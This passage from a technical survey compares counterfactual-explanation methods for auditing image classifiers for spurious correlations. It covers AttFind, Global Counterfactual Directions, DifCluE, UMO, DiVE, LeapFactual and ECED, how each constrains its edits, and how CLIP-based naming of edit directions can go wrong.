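$$\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited image and $C_y$ is the classifier's score for class $y$. The score is a logit, the number that the classifier computes before it converts its result to a probability. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so they can hide an effect. A drop of 2 in the logit takes a probability from 0.99 only to about 0.93, but it takes a probability of 0.73 to 0.27. With logits, AttFind counts the two effects as equal.

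Discarding the explained images lets the search find cues that affect only a minority. Suppose 1,000 faces are labelled "old", 600 of them have glasses, and removing the glasses sharply raises the "young" score. AttFind then discards those 600 faces and uses the remaining 400 to choose the next coordinate, whereas keeping all 1,000 might lead it to another coordinate that matters for the same 600. If the threshold for discarding an image is too low, AttFind discards images on weak evidence, and if it is too high, the same images keep dominating the average.

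AttFind also rejects some of the directions that Li and Xu's loss rewards. If shifting a coordinate up and shifting it down both raise the score, the coordinate has no consistent effect, and a person could not describe it as "more of this makes the face look younger". However, AttFind checks only the average effect, and only one step in each direction.

With $N$ images and $K$ coordinates, AttFind needs $N$ classifier calls for the originals and $2NK$ for the edits. For 1,000 images and 5,000 coordinates, that means generating and classifying about 10 million images. One full pass is enough, because every edit starts from the original image and the results do not depend on which coordinates AttFind has already kept. Later rounds only need to average the stored results over fewer images. An implementation that follows the pseudo-code literally would repeat the calls in every round and could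 make up to $M$ times as many.

Testing coordinates separately misses cues that only work in combination. If an attribute depends on three coordinates that each have little effect alone, AttFind will rank all three low. StylEx partly makes up for this when it explains a single image. It starts with the most influential coordinate on AttFind's list, then repeatedly adds the one with the most influence given those already chosen, until the predicted class flips. It searches only this list, so it cannot recover a coordinate that AttFind left out. In one example, changing any one of three attributes of a sick leaf had little effect on the classifier's probability, but changing all three made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

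The procedure also works with more than two classes. On a classifier of 200 bird species, the procedure's top coordinates for Brewer's blackbird matched attributes that the dataset's own taxonomy uses to describe birds.

AttFind needs only the classifier's outputs, but training the StylEx generator requires the classifier's gradients. An auditor with only black-box access can still run AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN. The earlier comparison suggests that this works almost as well as using StylEx for faces but doesn't work for retinal photographs.

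### A proxy for a model without gradients

Sobieski and Biecek also assume black-box access, but they replace the exhaustive test with a small network trained to imitate the target model near one image. They can then compute gradients through this network.

The method encodes one source image with the diffusion autoencoder and adds random perturbations, drawn from a ball of radius 4, to the image's semantic vector $z_{sem}$, while keeping the noise map fixed. It decodes each perturbed vector into an image and records the target model's score for that image and the image's perceptual distance from the source. The proxy network, which has only five layers, learns to predict both values from the vector alone.

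If $p^f$ is the proxy's estimate of the score and $p^s$ its estimate of the distance, the quantity to reduce is

$$q(z) = p^f(z) + \lambda\, p^s(z)$$

Sobieski and Biecek set $\lambda$ to 1. The gradient of $q$ at the source image's vector is

$$d_g = \nabla_z\, q(z_{sem})$$

and $-d_g$ is the direction in which $q$ falls fastest. They call this the g-direction.

It is only one direction, so they derive more from the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of $q$, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the curvature along it. For a step of size $\alpha$ along an eigenvector $v$ of length 1 with eigenvalue $\mu$,

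$$q(z_{sem} + \alpha v) \approx q(z_{sem}) + \alpha\, d_g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu\alpha^2$$

Sobieski and Biecek sort the eigenvectors, which they call h-directions, by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. According to the formula, some h-directions work better than others because a long step in either direction lowers $q$ when $\mu$ is large and negative but raises it when $\mu$ is large and positive. The sorting doesn't separate these two cases, which may partly explain why the flip rate jumps up and down along the list for some classifiers.

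The proxy greatly reduces the number of queries needed. An auditor could estimate the gradient directly by nudging each of the 512 numbers in turn, which would take about 500 calls, but the result would describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The Hessian has more than 131,000 distinct entries, and estimating it in the same way would take at least that many calls. Sobieski and Biecek get both from the proxy, and the results stop improving at about 8,000 perturbations. However, 8,000 samples cannot determine 131,000 entries, so the h-directions depend partly on how the proxy estimates the rest, and they have to be judged by their flip rates.

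To apply a direction to a new image, the method tries 128 step sizes, evenly spaced from 0 to 3, and keeps the edited image with the lowest combined score. Because the step size along the shared direction can differ between images, the flip rates are higher than they would be if the method added one fixed vector to every image.

The table gives these flip rates for two sets of celebrity faces and for CheXpert, a set of about 200,000 chest X-rays. The last column gives the rate for the h-direction that flipped the most images. This direction was chosen after the flip rates were measured, which favours it slightly.

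| Images | Classifier | g-direction, % | Best h-direction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Age | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| CelebA-HQ | Smile | 97.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Age | 96.0 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | Smile | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 91.1 | 86.3 |
| CheXpert | Lung opacity | 91.4 | 81.2 |
| CheXpert | Support devices | 89.4 | 78.7 |
| CheXpert | Lung lesion | 74.7 | 55.2 |
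| CheXpert | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 78.3 | 99.2 |

The face results match those of methods with much more access to the classifier or its training data. On CelebA-HQ, the white-box methods DiME and ACE flipped the prediction for 95 to 97 per cent of the images for the same two classifiers. TiME, an earlier black-box method, reached 89.9 per cent for age and 97.1 per cent for smile, but it used a generator about six times as large and had access to the classifier's training data. The X-ray results are lower and vary more. For atelectasis, the best h-direction flipped the prediction for almost all the images, while the g-direction left it unchanged for more than a fifth of them, so an auditor should not rely on the gradient alone.

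The choice of source image makes little difference to the flip rate. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search for the CelebA-HQ age classifier with five source images, and the resulting directions flipped the prediction for an average of 96.4 per cent of a sample of 128 images, with a standard deviation of 0.8. All five directions altered the skin, but the visible changes differed considerably, including those to the eyes and chin. An auditor who runs the search once would therefore see only one of several ways to flip the classifier's prediction, and that direction may not correspond to a single named attribute.

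A high flip rate also doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation. For the smile classifier, the g-direction mostly changed the lips and teeth, which a smile classifier should respond to. Sobieski and Biecek planted no biases in these experiments, so their flip rates measure how well the search changes predictions but don't show how often it would expose a fault.

Sobieski and Biecek also used a generator trained only on celebrity faces to edit ImageNet photographs for a general object classifier. The g-direction flipped the prediction from "military uniform" to "pajama" for 91 per cent of images, from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88 per cent and from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" for 90 per cent. They take this as evidence that the method works even when the generator's training data do not represent the images under test. However, a generator trained only on faces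 is unlikely to have a direction for the shape of a banjo, so some of these flips may come from changes that a person could not describe.

The search also works with generative models other than diffusion autoencoders. With StyleGAN-XL, a later and larger version of StyleGAN, the g-direction flipped 76 per cent of the CelebA-HQ images for age and 92 per cent for smile. With ALAE, an autoencoder trained like a GAN, the figures were 71 and 98 per cent. The lower rates for age may be acceptable in exchange for speed. Sobieski and Biecek ran 250 denoising passes to decode each image, so testing 128 step sizes takes 32,000 passes per photograph, while a StyleGAN needs 128.

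### Directions from clusters

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) uses the same kind of latent space but takes its directions from groups of images. A class can contain several distinct types. Melanomas, for example, may be asymmetrical, unevenly coloured or irregular at the edges. A single direction towards the class might blend these features, so DifCluE looks for one direction per type.

It encodes the images with a diffusion autoencoder and divides the semantic vectors into $k$ groups by k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's weights $w_j$ for group $j$ serve as the direction towards that group:

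$$z'_{sem} = z_{sem} + \alpha w_j$$

To test this, Jain and colleagues put two kinds of CelebA face, those with bangs and those with blond hair, under one label and checked whether DifCluE could separate them again. They compared it with DISSECT, an earlier method that also produces several counterfactuals per class. DifCluE's images were somewhat more realistic, scoring 9.26 against 11.0 on a measure where lower is better. DISSECT's were slightly easier to tell apart, with a separate classifier correctly identifying which of the two edits had been made 95 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for DifCluE. DISSECT has to be retrained whenever someone wants more counterfactuals, while DifCluE only needs new clusters.

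The method's weakness for diagnosis is that it chooses directions without using the target model. The directions describe how the images differ, but the target model may ignore those differences. An auditor would have to apply each direction and measure the flip rate, or cluster the images by the target model's predicted classes instead of the true labels. Choosing the number of clusters is also difficult. Jain and colleagues knew that they had merged two kinds of face, but an auditor looking for unknown cues wouldn't know how many clusters to use.

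### Matching the search to the access and the budget

The table lists what each search needs, where $N$ is the number of images, $K$ the number of style coordinates and $k$ the number of edit vectors or clusters.

| Search | What it needs from the target model | Main cost | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation loss | Gradients | 6,000 generated images for a face classifier | One direction |
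| UMO | Gradients | $k$ edited images per update | $k$ edit vectors |
| AttFind | Output scores | $2NK + N$ calls | A ranked list of coordinates |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Output scores | About 8,000 calls, then 128 per image | One g-direction and several h-directions |
| DifCluE | Nothing during the search | Encoding and clustering the images | $k$ directions |

The figure for the total variation loss comes from Li and Xu's settings for faces, 1,000 updates with six images each. Their runs on toys and shapes generated 1.28 million images, but these were small and took little compute to produce.

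UMO is the best method to start with when white-box access and a ready-made StyleGAN are available. It finds several cues in one run, and its loss has a definite goal that a fluctuating prediction cannot satisfy. The total variation loss is more useful when a flip in the prediction is unlikely or unnecessary. Li and Xu used it with generators that each produced a single category, such as bedrooms, to find which changes lowered the classifier's confidence in that category. With this loss, it is best to plot the predictions along the row and discard directions on which they go up and down.

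With black-box access, the choice of method depends on the price of each call to the classifier. Suppose a company charges one cent per image. AttFind's 10 million calls would cost 100,000 dollars. Sobieski and Biecek's method would need about 8,000 calls for the proxy and another 16,000 to test a direction on 128 images, which would cost roughly 240 dollars. If the auditor can run the classifier on their own machine, AttFind becomes practical. Its advantage is that each entry on its list is a single style coordinate with a measured effect, which a person can usually describe more easily than a mixture of 512 numbers.

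The black-box methods here still require the auditor to see a graded score. If the service returns only a label, AttFind can count how many images flip but can't detect a coordinate that moves the score without changing the label. The proxy network would have to train on zeros and ones, and it would learn nothing about the classifier if none of the perturbations around the source image changed the label. Sobieski and Biecek did not test this case.

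There is no direct evidence on which search finds the most spurious correlations. None of the papers behind these methods compares its search with another in the table, and their experiments use different generators, classifiers and measures of success. A fair test would plant biases in one set of classifiers, give every search the same generator and number of calls, and count how many of the biases each search found.

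## Keeping the search away from trivial and meaningless edits

All of these searches reward an edit for changing the target model's prediction, but an edit can do that without exposing a spurious correlation. The simplest way to change a gender classifier's answer from "male" to "female" is to turn the man into a woman. The classifier is then right about both images, so the counterfactual pair shows only that it works. When Li and Xu compared methods on a gender classifier, a rival method produced a row of faces that gradually changed from male to female. Their method, which has a constraint against this, turned the head instead.

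An edit can also flip the prediction without changing anything that people can see or describe. In their user study, Li and Xu asked volunteers what changed along a row of images. The volunteers often chose "cannot tell" for the rival method's rows in two of the four categories of objects and scenes. Other edits may change so much that nobody can tell which change mattered. The search therefore needs additional constraints.

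### Keeping the true class

Li and Xu use geometry to discourage a change of class. They first find the direction $w_t$ of the target attribute, which is the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. They then penalise the search direction $w_b$ for pointing along it. Ignoring signs, the penalty is

$$L_\perp = |w_b^\top w_t| + \sum_k |w_b^\top w_k|$$

The signs must be ignored because a direction exactly opposite to $w_t$ would change the class just as much. Each $w_k$ is the direction of an attribute the auditor already knows about and does not want to find again. The search minimises $L_V + \lambda L_\perp$, where $L_V$ is the total variation loss and $\lambda$ is 10 for the toys and shapes and 100 for faces.

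Excluding known attributes makes it possible to search repeatedly for new cues. When Li and Xu excluded age, glasses, pose and smiling from a search on gender classifiers, the search found lighting and a hair direction that changed baldness in male faces and hair length in female ones. But the method needs labels for the target attribute and every known attribute, because each excluded direction comes from supervised training.

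The table shows how the penalty changed the average cosines of the directions found on SmallNORB and dSprites.

| Images | Penalty applied to | Cosine with target attribute | Cosine with planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | Nothing | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| SmallNORB | Target attribute | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| SmallNORB | Target and known attributes | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| dSprites | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| dSprites | Target and known attributes | 0.13 | 0.17 |

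With the full penalty on SmallNORB, the cosine with the target attribute fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but the cosine with the true bias also fell, from 0.25 to 0.23. Li and Xu suggest that the extra constraint makes the optimisation harder. Excluding the known attributes seems to have lowered the cosine with the true bias, since penalising the target attribute alone (second row) did not. But these differences are small, and results varied widely between settings. The cosines with the true bias also stayed no better than chance, so the penalty moved the search away from the target attribute but not towards the true bias.

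More seriously, the penalty may exclude the cue the auditor needs. Suppose that most of the women in the generator's training images have long hair, and the directions for gender and hair length have a cosine of 0.6. A direction exactly perpendicular to the gender direction can then have a cosine of at most 0.8 with hair length. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the limit falls to 0.44, so the search can recover less of the cue when the correlation is stronger.

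Li and Xu reply that their penalty is soft and still allows some overlap. When they tried a strict constraint, the search failed to find the bias. They also trained generators on images with the same skew as the classifier's training data. The cosine with the planted cue was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for balanced data, but this is weak reassurance because both figures are close to chance. More usefully, they found the hair direction in StyleGAN's W space but not in the space of its random input codes, where attributes are more entangled.

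They also avoid the problem by using a generator that produces only one class. A generator trained only on cats cannot turn a cat into a dog, so the search needs no penalty or attribute labels. But this approach requires a separate generator for each class.

UMO checks the class in the finished image instead. Wang and colleagues give CLIP a list of class names, such as "male" and "female", and CLIP assigns each a probability according to how well it matches the image. If $Q(x)$ stands for these probabilities, the added loss is

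$$L_{CLIP}(\hat{x}_i) = L_{CE}\left(Q(x_i),\; Q(\hat{x}_i)\right)$$

The loss discourages edits that change CLIP's classification. It needs only the class names, not labelled images. It allows edits to correlated cues such as hair length, in any latent direction, as long as CLIP still classifies the image as its original class.

This condition is also the method's weakness, because CLIP may have learned the same correlation as the target model from its large collection of images and captions. Suppose CLIP gives a smiling man a probability of 0.9 of being male, but only 0.6 when the smile is removed. If CLIP's original prediction serves as the target, the cross-entropy rises by about 0.23. UMO gives this term a weight of 10, so removing the smile adds about 2.3 to the total loss. For a face that the target model also rates at 0.9, flipping the prediction lowers the target loss by only 1.75.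 Removing the smile would therefore raise the total loss, so the search would avoid that edit and the diagnosis would miss the bias.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues do not test what happens when CLIP shares the target model's bias, because planting the smile bias in the target model did not affect CLIP. They assume that CLIP is good enough for common settings, and describe its use as a proof of concept, with the option of replacing it with a better model. But a better model may still share the bias. It would be safer to repeat the search with a lower weight on the CLIP term and ask people whether the class has changed.

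### Steering away from the strongest factors

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiVE, a method that tries to avoid the obvious edit without using labels for the target attribute. DiVE encodes a photograph as 128 numbers with a variational autoencoder, then searches for several changes to this code that should each flip the classifier's prediction. One loss keeps the edited image close to the original, and another penalises pairs of changes that point in similar directions.

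The second loss is not enough to prevent trivial edits. Several numbers in the code may affect a smile, so DiVE could return four perpendicular changes that all add a smile. The method therefore measures how strongly each number influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\; \nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^\top\right]$$

Here $p(y|z)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$ on the image decoded from $z$. The average runs over images, their codes and the labels that the classifier might give. With two classes, and $p$ as the probability of one of them, the diagonal entry for number $k$ simplifies to

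$$F_{kk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_k}\right)^2\right]$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and changes by 0.2 per unit of $z_k$, the image contributes 0.16 to this average. If $p$ changes by only 0.02 per unit, the image contributes 0.0016. Rodríguez and colleagues expect the latent numbers with the largest averages to represent the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. The simpler version of their method sorts the latent numbers by their averages and divides them into groups, so that some searches cannot change the most influential ones.

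A stronger version also uses the off-diagonal entries to find which numbers influence the classifier together. Spectral clustering, a method for finding closely connected groups, divides the code into groups of such numbers, and each search may change only one group. If all the numbers that control the smile are in one group, searches in the other groups can flip the prediction only by changing something else.

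The assumption that the strongest factor is trivial can fail. If a classifier learned the spurious cue more thoroughly than the intended attribute, the cue will have the largest Fisher values, and an auditor who discards the strongest group will miss it. It is better to generate edits from every group and look at the images before deciding which are trivial.

Rodríguez and colleagues used a separate face model as an "oracle" to measure success. They counted an edit as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but the oracle disagreed with the new label. For a classifier of the attribute "young", 43.5 per cent of plain DiVE's edits were non-trivial. Sorting the groups alone did not improve this share (43.0 per cent), but clustering raised it to 51.1 per cent.

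The result was weaker when people judged the images. Rodríguez and colleagues asked 20 people whether the relevant attribute was present in edited faces, using images chosen to cover all 40 CelebA attributes. Based on their answers, 38.7 per cent of plain DiVE's edits were non-trivial, compared with 41.9 per cent with clustering. The correlation between the people's answers and the oracle's ranged from only 0.17 to 0.37 across the methods tested. This weak correlation is also a reason for caution about UMO, which relies on one model to decide whether the class has changed.

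Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on a spurious correlation, using a smile classifier trained on faces in which the men smiled and the women did not. They flipped its predictions and used the oracle to count how often the person's apparent gender also changed. The table compares this classifier with one trained without the bias. The last column is the difference between each classifier's accuracy on men and on women, which estimates how much it actually relied on gender.

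| Smile classifier | Edit towards | Edits that changed gender | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.07 | 0.00 |

DiVE's edits changed gender much more often for the biased classifier, so they revealed the bias. But its strength is hard to judge from these numbers, because the last two columns measure different things and an edit that only adds a smile can flip the prediction without changing gender. The table also gives results only for plain DiVE, so it does not show whether the Fisher information helped.

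A test on letters gives better evidence of this. Rodríguez and colleagues assigned each of 16 letters its own set of similar fonts, so that a classifier could use the font as a cue. They trained the autoencoder on 32 other characters. In one example, an edit made the classifier read an "o" as a "u", but the oracle did not. They report that the versions with Fisher information found such edits more successfully than plain DiVE.

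### Between the learned and the true boundary

A classifier divides images into classes at a learned boundary, which may differ from the true one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, point out that searches by optimisation usually stop just after crossing the learned boundary, so an edited 8 that the classifier labels a 6 may lack important features of a real 6. They consider this a defect because they want counterfactuals that look like typical members of the new class.

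An auditor can find evidence of a spurious correlation in images that lie between the two boundaries, where the classifier's answer has changed but the true class has not. The classifier has made a mistake on such an image, and the edit may show why. Moving the image past the true boundary would remove this evidence and produce the trivial edit again.

LeapFactual can produce both kinds of image. It learns a flow, which is a rule $v$ for moving latent codes gradually from one distribution to another. Running the flow one way with the current label $y$ removes information about the class, and running it back with the desired label $\hat{y}$ adds information about the new class:

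$$z_{lift} = z + \int_1^0 \gamma_{lift}\, v(\tau, z(\tau), y)\, d\tau$$

$$z_{land} = z_{lift} + \int_0^1 \gamma_{land}\, v(\tau, z(\tau), \hat{y})\, d\tau$$

When the step sizes $\gamma_{lift}$ and $\gamma_{land}$ are small and equal, each round blends in a little of the new class, and the process can stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. Further rounds with $\gamma_{land}$ larger than $\gamma_{lift}$ add more of the new class and can move the image past the true boundary.

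Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit on galaxy photographs. They first trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, which reached 81.1 per cent accuracy. They then added edited images to its training data, each labelled with the class the edit was meant to produce. Images that stopped at the learned boundary lowered the accuracy to 79.7 per cent, while those with the extra injection raised it to 82.4 per cent. This suggests that many of the first group had not really changed class, so their new labels were wrong.

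An auditor could compare an edit before and after the injection. Features that appear only afterward belong to a typical member of the new class, but were evidently not needed to change the classifier's prediction. The weakness of this comparison is that the flow learns what each class looks like from the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier labels most smiling people as male, the flow may add a smile as part of "male". Cao and colleagues suggest that their counterfactuals could help identify such shortcuts, but leave this for future work.

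LeapFactual also works when the auditor can see only labels. Cao and colleagues tested this with CLIP standing in for a human annotator who labelled faces as smiling or not, and the method had no access to CLIP's gradients. After five blending rounds, 70.6 per cent of 1,024 edited images had the desired label, and after 20 rounds 99.3 per cent did. Training the flow takes more compute as the latent space grows, which limits LeapFactual's use with large diffusion models.

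### Leaving the rest of the image alone

An edit can keep the true class and still be too cluttered to interpret. UMO adds two penalties against this. The first uses the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches at the same position in two images. For patches with mean brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, its standard form is

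$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The index is 1 for identical patches and falls when brightness, contrast or pattern changes. The penalty rises as the index falls.

The second penalty is the L1 norm of the edit vector, $\|\Delta s\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It favours edits that change only a few style channels. Changing one channel by 1 gives a penalty of 1, but changing 100 channels by 0.1 each gives a penalty of 10, although both vectors have the same Euclidean length. The penalty works best if each channel controls a single visual property.

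Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on UMO's target, CLIP and SSIM losses by trial and error, settling on 1, 10 and 100. Each loss has its own scale, so a larger weight does not mean that a loss is more important. An auditor who changes the generator or the image size may have to tune the weights again.

Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn to show what it does, using the gender classifier with the planted smile bias. The full method removed the smile and kept the man's apparent gender. Without the target loss, the image hardly changed, and without the CLIP term, the man came to look like a woman. Removing the SSIM term changed the contrast, and removing the L1 norm led to needless edits around the eyes. These results fit the intended role of each term, but the evidence consists of pictures for one classifier. They report no counts of how often each fault occurred and no test of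 whether removing a term made the final list of attributes less accurate.

Using the SSIM term also means judging which changes matter. A classifier may depend on contrast, or on the colour of a whole tissue slide, and the term penalises changes to these cues more than a small change to the mouth. Even with this penalty, UMO found changes in contrast and exposure for a gender classifier in the run with four edit vectors. If the auditor suspects a cue that affects the whole image, it makes sense to rerun the search with a lower SSIM weight.

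### Edits that nobody can see

Cao and colleagues note that weighting similarity too heavily can lead a search to adversarial examples. Pixels can vary in many more ways than natural images do, which leaves room for tiny changes that flip the prediction. A generator reduces this risk but does not remove it, because StyleSpace also allows unnatural combinations of style values.

The problem is worse if the target model is not adversarially robust, meaning it was not trained to resist such perturbations. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case and criticises an earlier diffusion method, DVCE, which uses a second, robust classifier to guide the edit. If the gradients of the two classifiers point in very different directions, DVCE relies mainly on the robust one. The edit then looks meaningful, but it may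 show what the robust classifier has learned rather than what the target model has.

Luu and colleagues do without the helper by limiting where the edit can occur. Their method, ECED, uses a class activation map, which is a heat map of the regions that contribute most to the target model's current prediction. It treats the hottest region as the foreground and tries to keep the rest unchanged. At each step, it computes the gradient for the desired class and sets the background part to zero, so the edit cannot consist of many tiny changes spread across the image.

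The remaining gradient still points in a useful direction. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ is the part inside the mask, then $u^\top v = \|v\|^2$, and the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}$$

The angle between the masked gradient and the full gradient is less than 90 degrees unless the gradient inside the mask is zero, so a small enough step still moves the prediction towards the desired class. If the mask holds a tenth of the gradient's squared length, the angle is about 72 degrees and progress is slow. ECED therefore needs more steps, but it concentrates the change in one region, where people are more likely to see it.

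However, the mask can hide a spurious cue, because a heat map of the current image cannot highlight anything absent from it. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, the edit that would reveal this is adding the tag to an empty corner, which ECED would probably treat as background. The method also edits one image at a time and returns no direction shared across images.

### Symptoms and remedies

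The table is organized by what an auditor is likely to see in the counterfactual pairs. Some of its remedies conflict, so it is best to change one setting at a time and look at new pairs after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The person or object changes class | The target loss rewards a real change of class | Add the CLIP term or the orthogonality penalty, or use a generator for a single class |
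| The image and the prediction barely change | The constraints outweigh the target loss | Lower the weights on the constraints |
| The prediction flips but viewers cannot say what changed | The search exploits an adversarial weakness, perhaps because the similarity weight is too high | Lower the similarity weight, or restrict the edit to one region |
| Contrast or colour shifts across the whole image | The SSIM weight is too low, or the model really depends on the shift | Change contrast or colour alone and measure the effect before raising the weight |
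| Many small, unrelated details change | The edit uses too many channels, or the latent space is entangled | Strengthen the L1 penalty or choose a better-separated latent space |
| Every search finds the same attribute | One strong factor dominates the prediction | Penalise its direction, or search separate groups of latent numbers |
| A suspected cue never appears | CLIP shares the bias, or the penalty excludes a correlated cue | Relax the constraint and ask people to judge the class |
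| The edited image looks halfway between two classes | The search stopped near the learned boundary | Ask people for the true class, then compare with an edit that goes further |

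## Giving a direction a name

A developer who wants to collect better training images needs a word for what a direction changes, such as "lipstick". People or a program can choose the word after the search. Other methods name every direction before the search. Any of these methods can misname a direction, and the developer may then collect the wrong images.

### People as namers

In the viewer test from *Explaining in Style*, people recognised StylEx's coordinates more reliably than those of an ordinary StyleGAN, except for leaves, where the two were almost equal. But people can recognise a change they have seen before without having a word for it.

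The second group's short descriptions are a better test of naming. The descriptions shared a word for all but one of StylEx's coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the ordinary StyleGAN's. This standard is lenient, since "darker hair" and "longer hair" share a word but call for different training images. Lang and colleagues chose faces and pets for this part of the study because laypeople know these subjects well. Naming coordinates for retinal photographs would probably require eye doctors.

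Li and Xu asked ten volunteers to name the most salient change in 40 examples of faces and 40 of objects and scenes, or to answer "cannot tell". The volunteers did not know which method had produced each example. For one combination of face classifier and generator, 68 per cent of the names they gave to Li and Xu's direction were baldness or hair length. For another, the most common answer was age, although the search penalised age. Skin tone came second with 36 per cent, and Li and Xu suspect that their method had not fully separated the two. An auditor who kept only the most common answer would miss this sign of entanglement.

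Both studies asked only for the most visible change. Suppose a direction whitens the teeth slightly and doubles the length of the hair. Most people will write "long hair", even if the classifier responds only to the teeth. Sobieski and Biecek offer some help with this by combining their directions with Latent Integrated Gradients, which produces a heat map. The method generates $m$ images $x^k$ along the path between the original $x$ and the edited image $x'$, and gives pixel $i$ the value

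$$\mathrm{LIG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{m}\,(x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i^k}$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output. A pixel gets a value of zero if the edit left it unchanged or if the classifier ignores it. In the example, the teeth would stand out and the hair would not. This standard formula needs the classifier's gradients, but Sobieski and Biecek present their combination as a black-box method. Heat maps are less useful for properties that have no particular place in the image, such as size or colour, as Lang and colleagues point out.

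### Matching the change to a word with CLIP

UMO replaces the human namers with CLIP. For each counterfactual pair, Wang and colleagues compute CLIP's image vectors for the original $x$ and the edited image $\hat{x}$, then subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta h = E_I(\hat{x}) - E_I(x)$$

The subtraction removes what the two images share, such as the face and the background. They treat the text in the same way. For the candidate "lipstick", they compute the text vector for "an image of a face, lipstick" and subtract the one for "an image of a face":

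$$\Delta t_i = E_T(t_i) - E_T(t_{base})$$

The similarity score of attribute $a_i$ is the inner product of the two differences, averaged over the image pairs and the generators:

$$S_{sim}(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_G\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\langle \Delta h, \Delta t_i \rangle\right]$$

The score is positive when the image changed in roughly the way the words did, and negative when it changed in the opposite way. A direction that removes smiles therefore gives "smiling" a negative score and may give "frowning" a positive one. When UMO trains several edit vectors, one may add smiles while another removes them. If an auditor pools the pairs from both, the scores for "smiling" largely cancel. It is safer to score each vector separately and to look at the names with the most negative scores as well as the most positive.

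The size of a score is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues write the score as a plain inner product and don't mention dividing by the vectors' lengths. If they don't divide, a stronger edit raises every score, and a phrase that moves CLIP's text vector twice as far gets twice the score even if it matches the edit equally well. Scores of 0.08 for a road scene and 0.12 for a face therefore don't show that the second name fits better.

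Wang and colleagues mention that candidate names can come from the vocabulary of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts, or from lists that users write. For their experiments, they asked the language model GPT-4 to act as an expert in model diagnosis and list every relevant attribute of a face, with values that fit the phrase "a face with ___". The list has more than 30 categories, including hairstyles, nose shapes and photo lighting, and contains rare items such as a monocle.

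Such a list contains many near-synonyms, which could fill all the top places. UMO therefore chooses names one at a time and penalises those that resemble names already chosen. If $S_r$ is the set of names chosen so far, the uniqueness score is 1 while the set is empty, and afterwards

$$S_{uni}(a_i) = 1 - \max_{t \in S_r}\,\langle E_T(a_i), E_T(t)\rangle$$

At each step, UMO adds the name with the largest product $S_{uni}(a_i) \cdot S_{sim}(a_i)$. The first name is always the one with the highest similarity score, so the penalty cannot correct that choice if it is wrong.

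### The lipstick example

Wang and colleagues tested the matching on two counterfactual pairs from an eyeglasses classifier. In both pairs, the most visible change was lipstick. They added 15 misleading candidates to the list, including "lip gloss", "bleeding lips" and "red hair", to see whether one of them would displace the right answer.

Without the uniqueness score, the correct name, "lipstick", ranked first (0.1270), followed by "full lips" (0.1106), "lip gloss" (0.1019), "wide lips" (0.0945) and "bleeding lips" (0.0897). "Full lips" reached 87 per cent of the score for "lipstick", and "bleeding lips" reached 71 per cent. The CLIP scores showed that the mouth had changed much more clearly than they showed how it had changed.

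The table shows the five names that UMO reported with the uniqueness score. The last column multiplies the two published values.

| Attribute | Similarity score | Uniqueness score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.1270 | 1.0000 | 0.1270 |
| Lip fillers | 0.0808 | 0.141 | 0.0114 |
| Red hair | 0.0696 | 0.2173 | 0.0151 |
| Yellow teeth | 0.0687 | 0.1870 | 0.0128 |
| Surprised | 0.0530 | 0.2036 | 0.0108 |

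"Red hair" appears below "lip fillers" despite having a larger product, although UMO chooses the name with the largest product at each step. Adding names to the list can only lower the uniqueness scores of the remaining candidates, so the winning product should never rise from one step to the next. Sorting the names by product would give an order consistent with this: lipstick, red hair, yellow teeth, lip fillers and surprised. Wang and colleagues may have sorted the finished list by similarity score instead, which would explain the discrepancy. They don't state at which step they took each uniqueness score, so we can't determine from the table the order in which UMO chose the names.

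The uniqueness scores are also low for unrelated names. A uniqueness score of 0.2173 for "red hair" means that its text vector has a similarity of about 0.78 to that of some name already chosen. For "surprised", the similarity is about 0.80. The penalty therefore removes about four fifths of the score even for an unrelated name, and which names are chosen next depends on small differences between text vectors.

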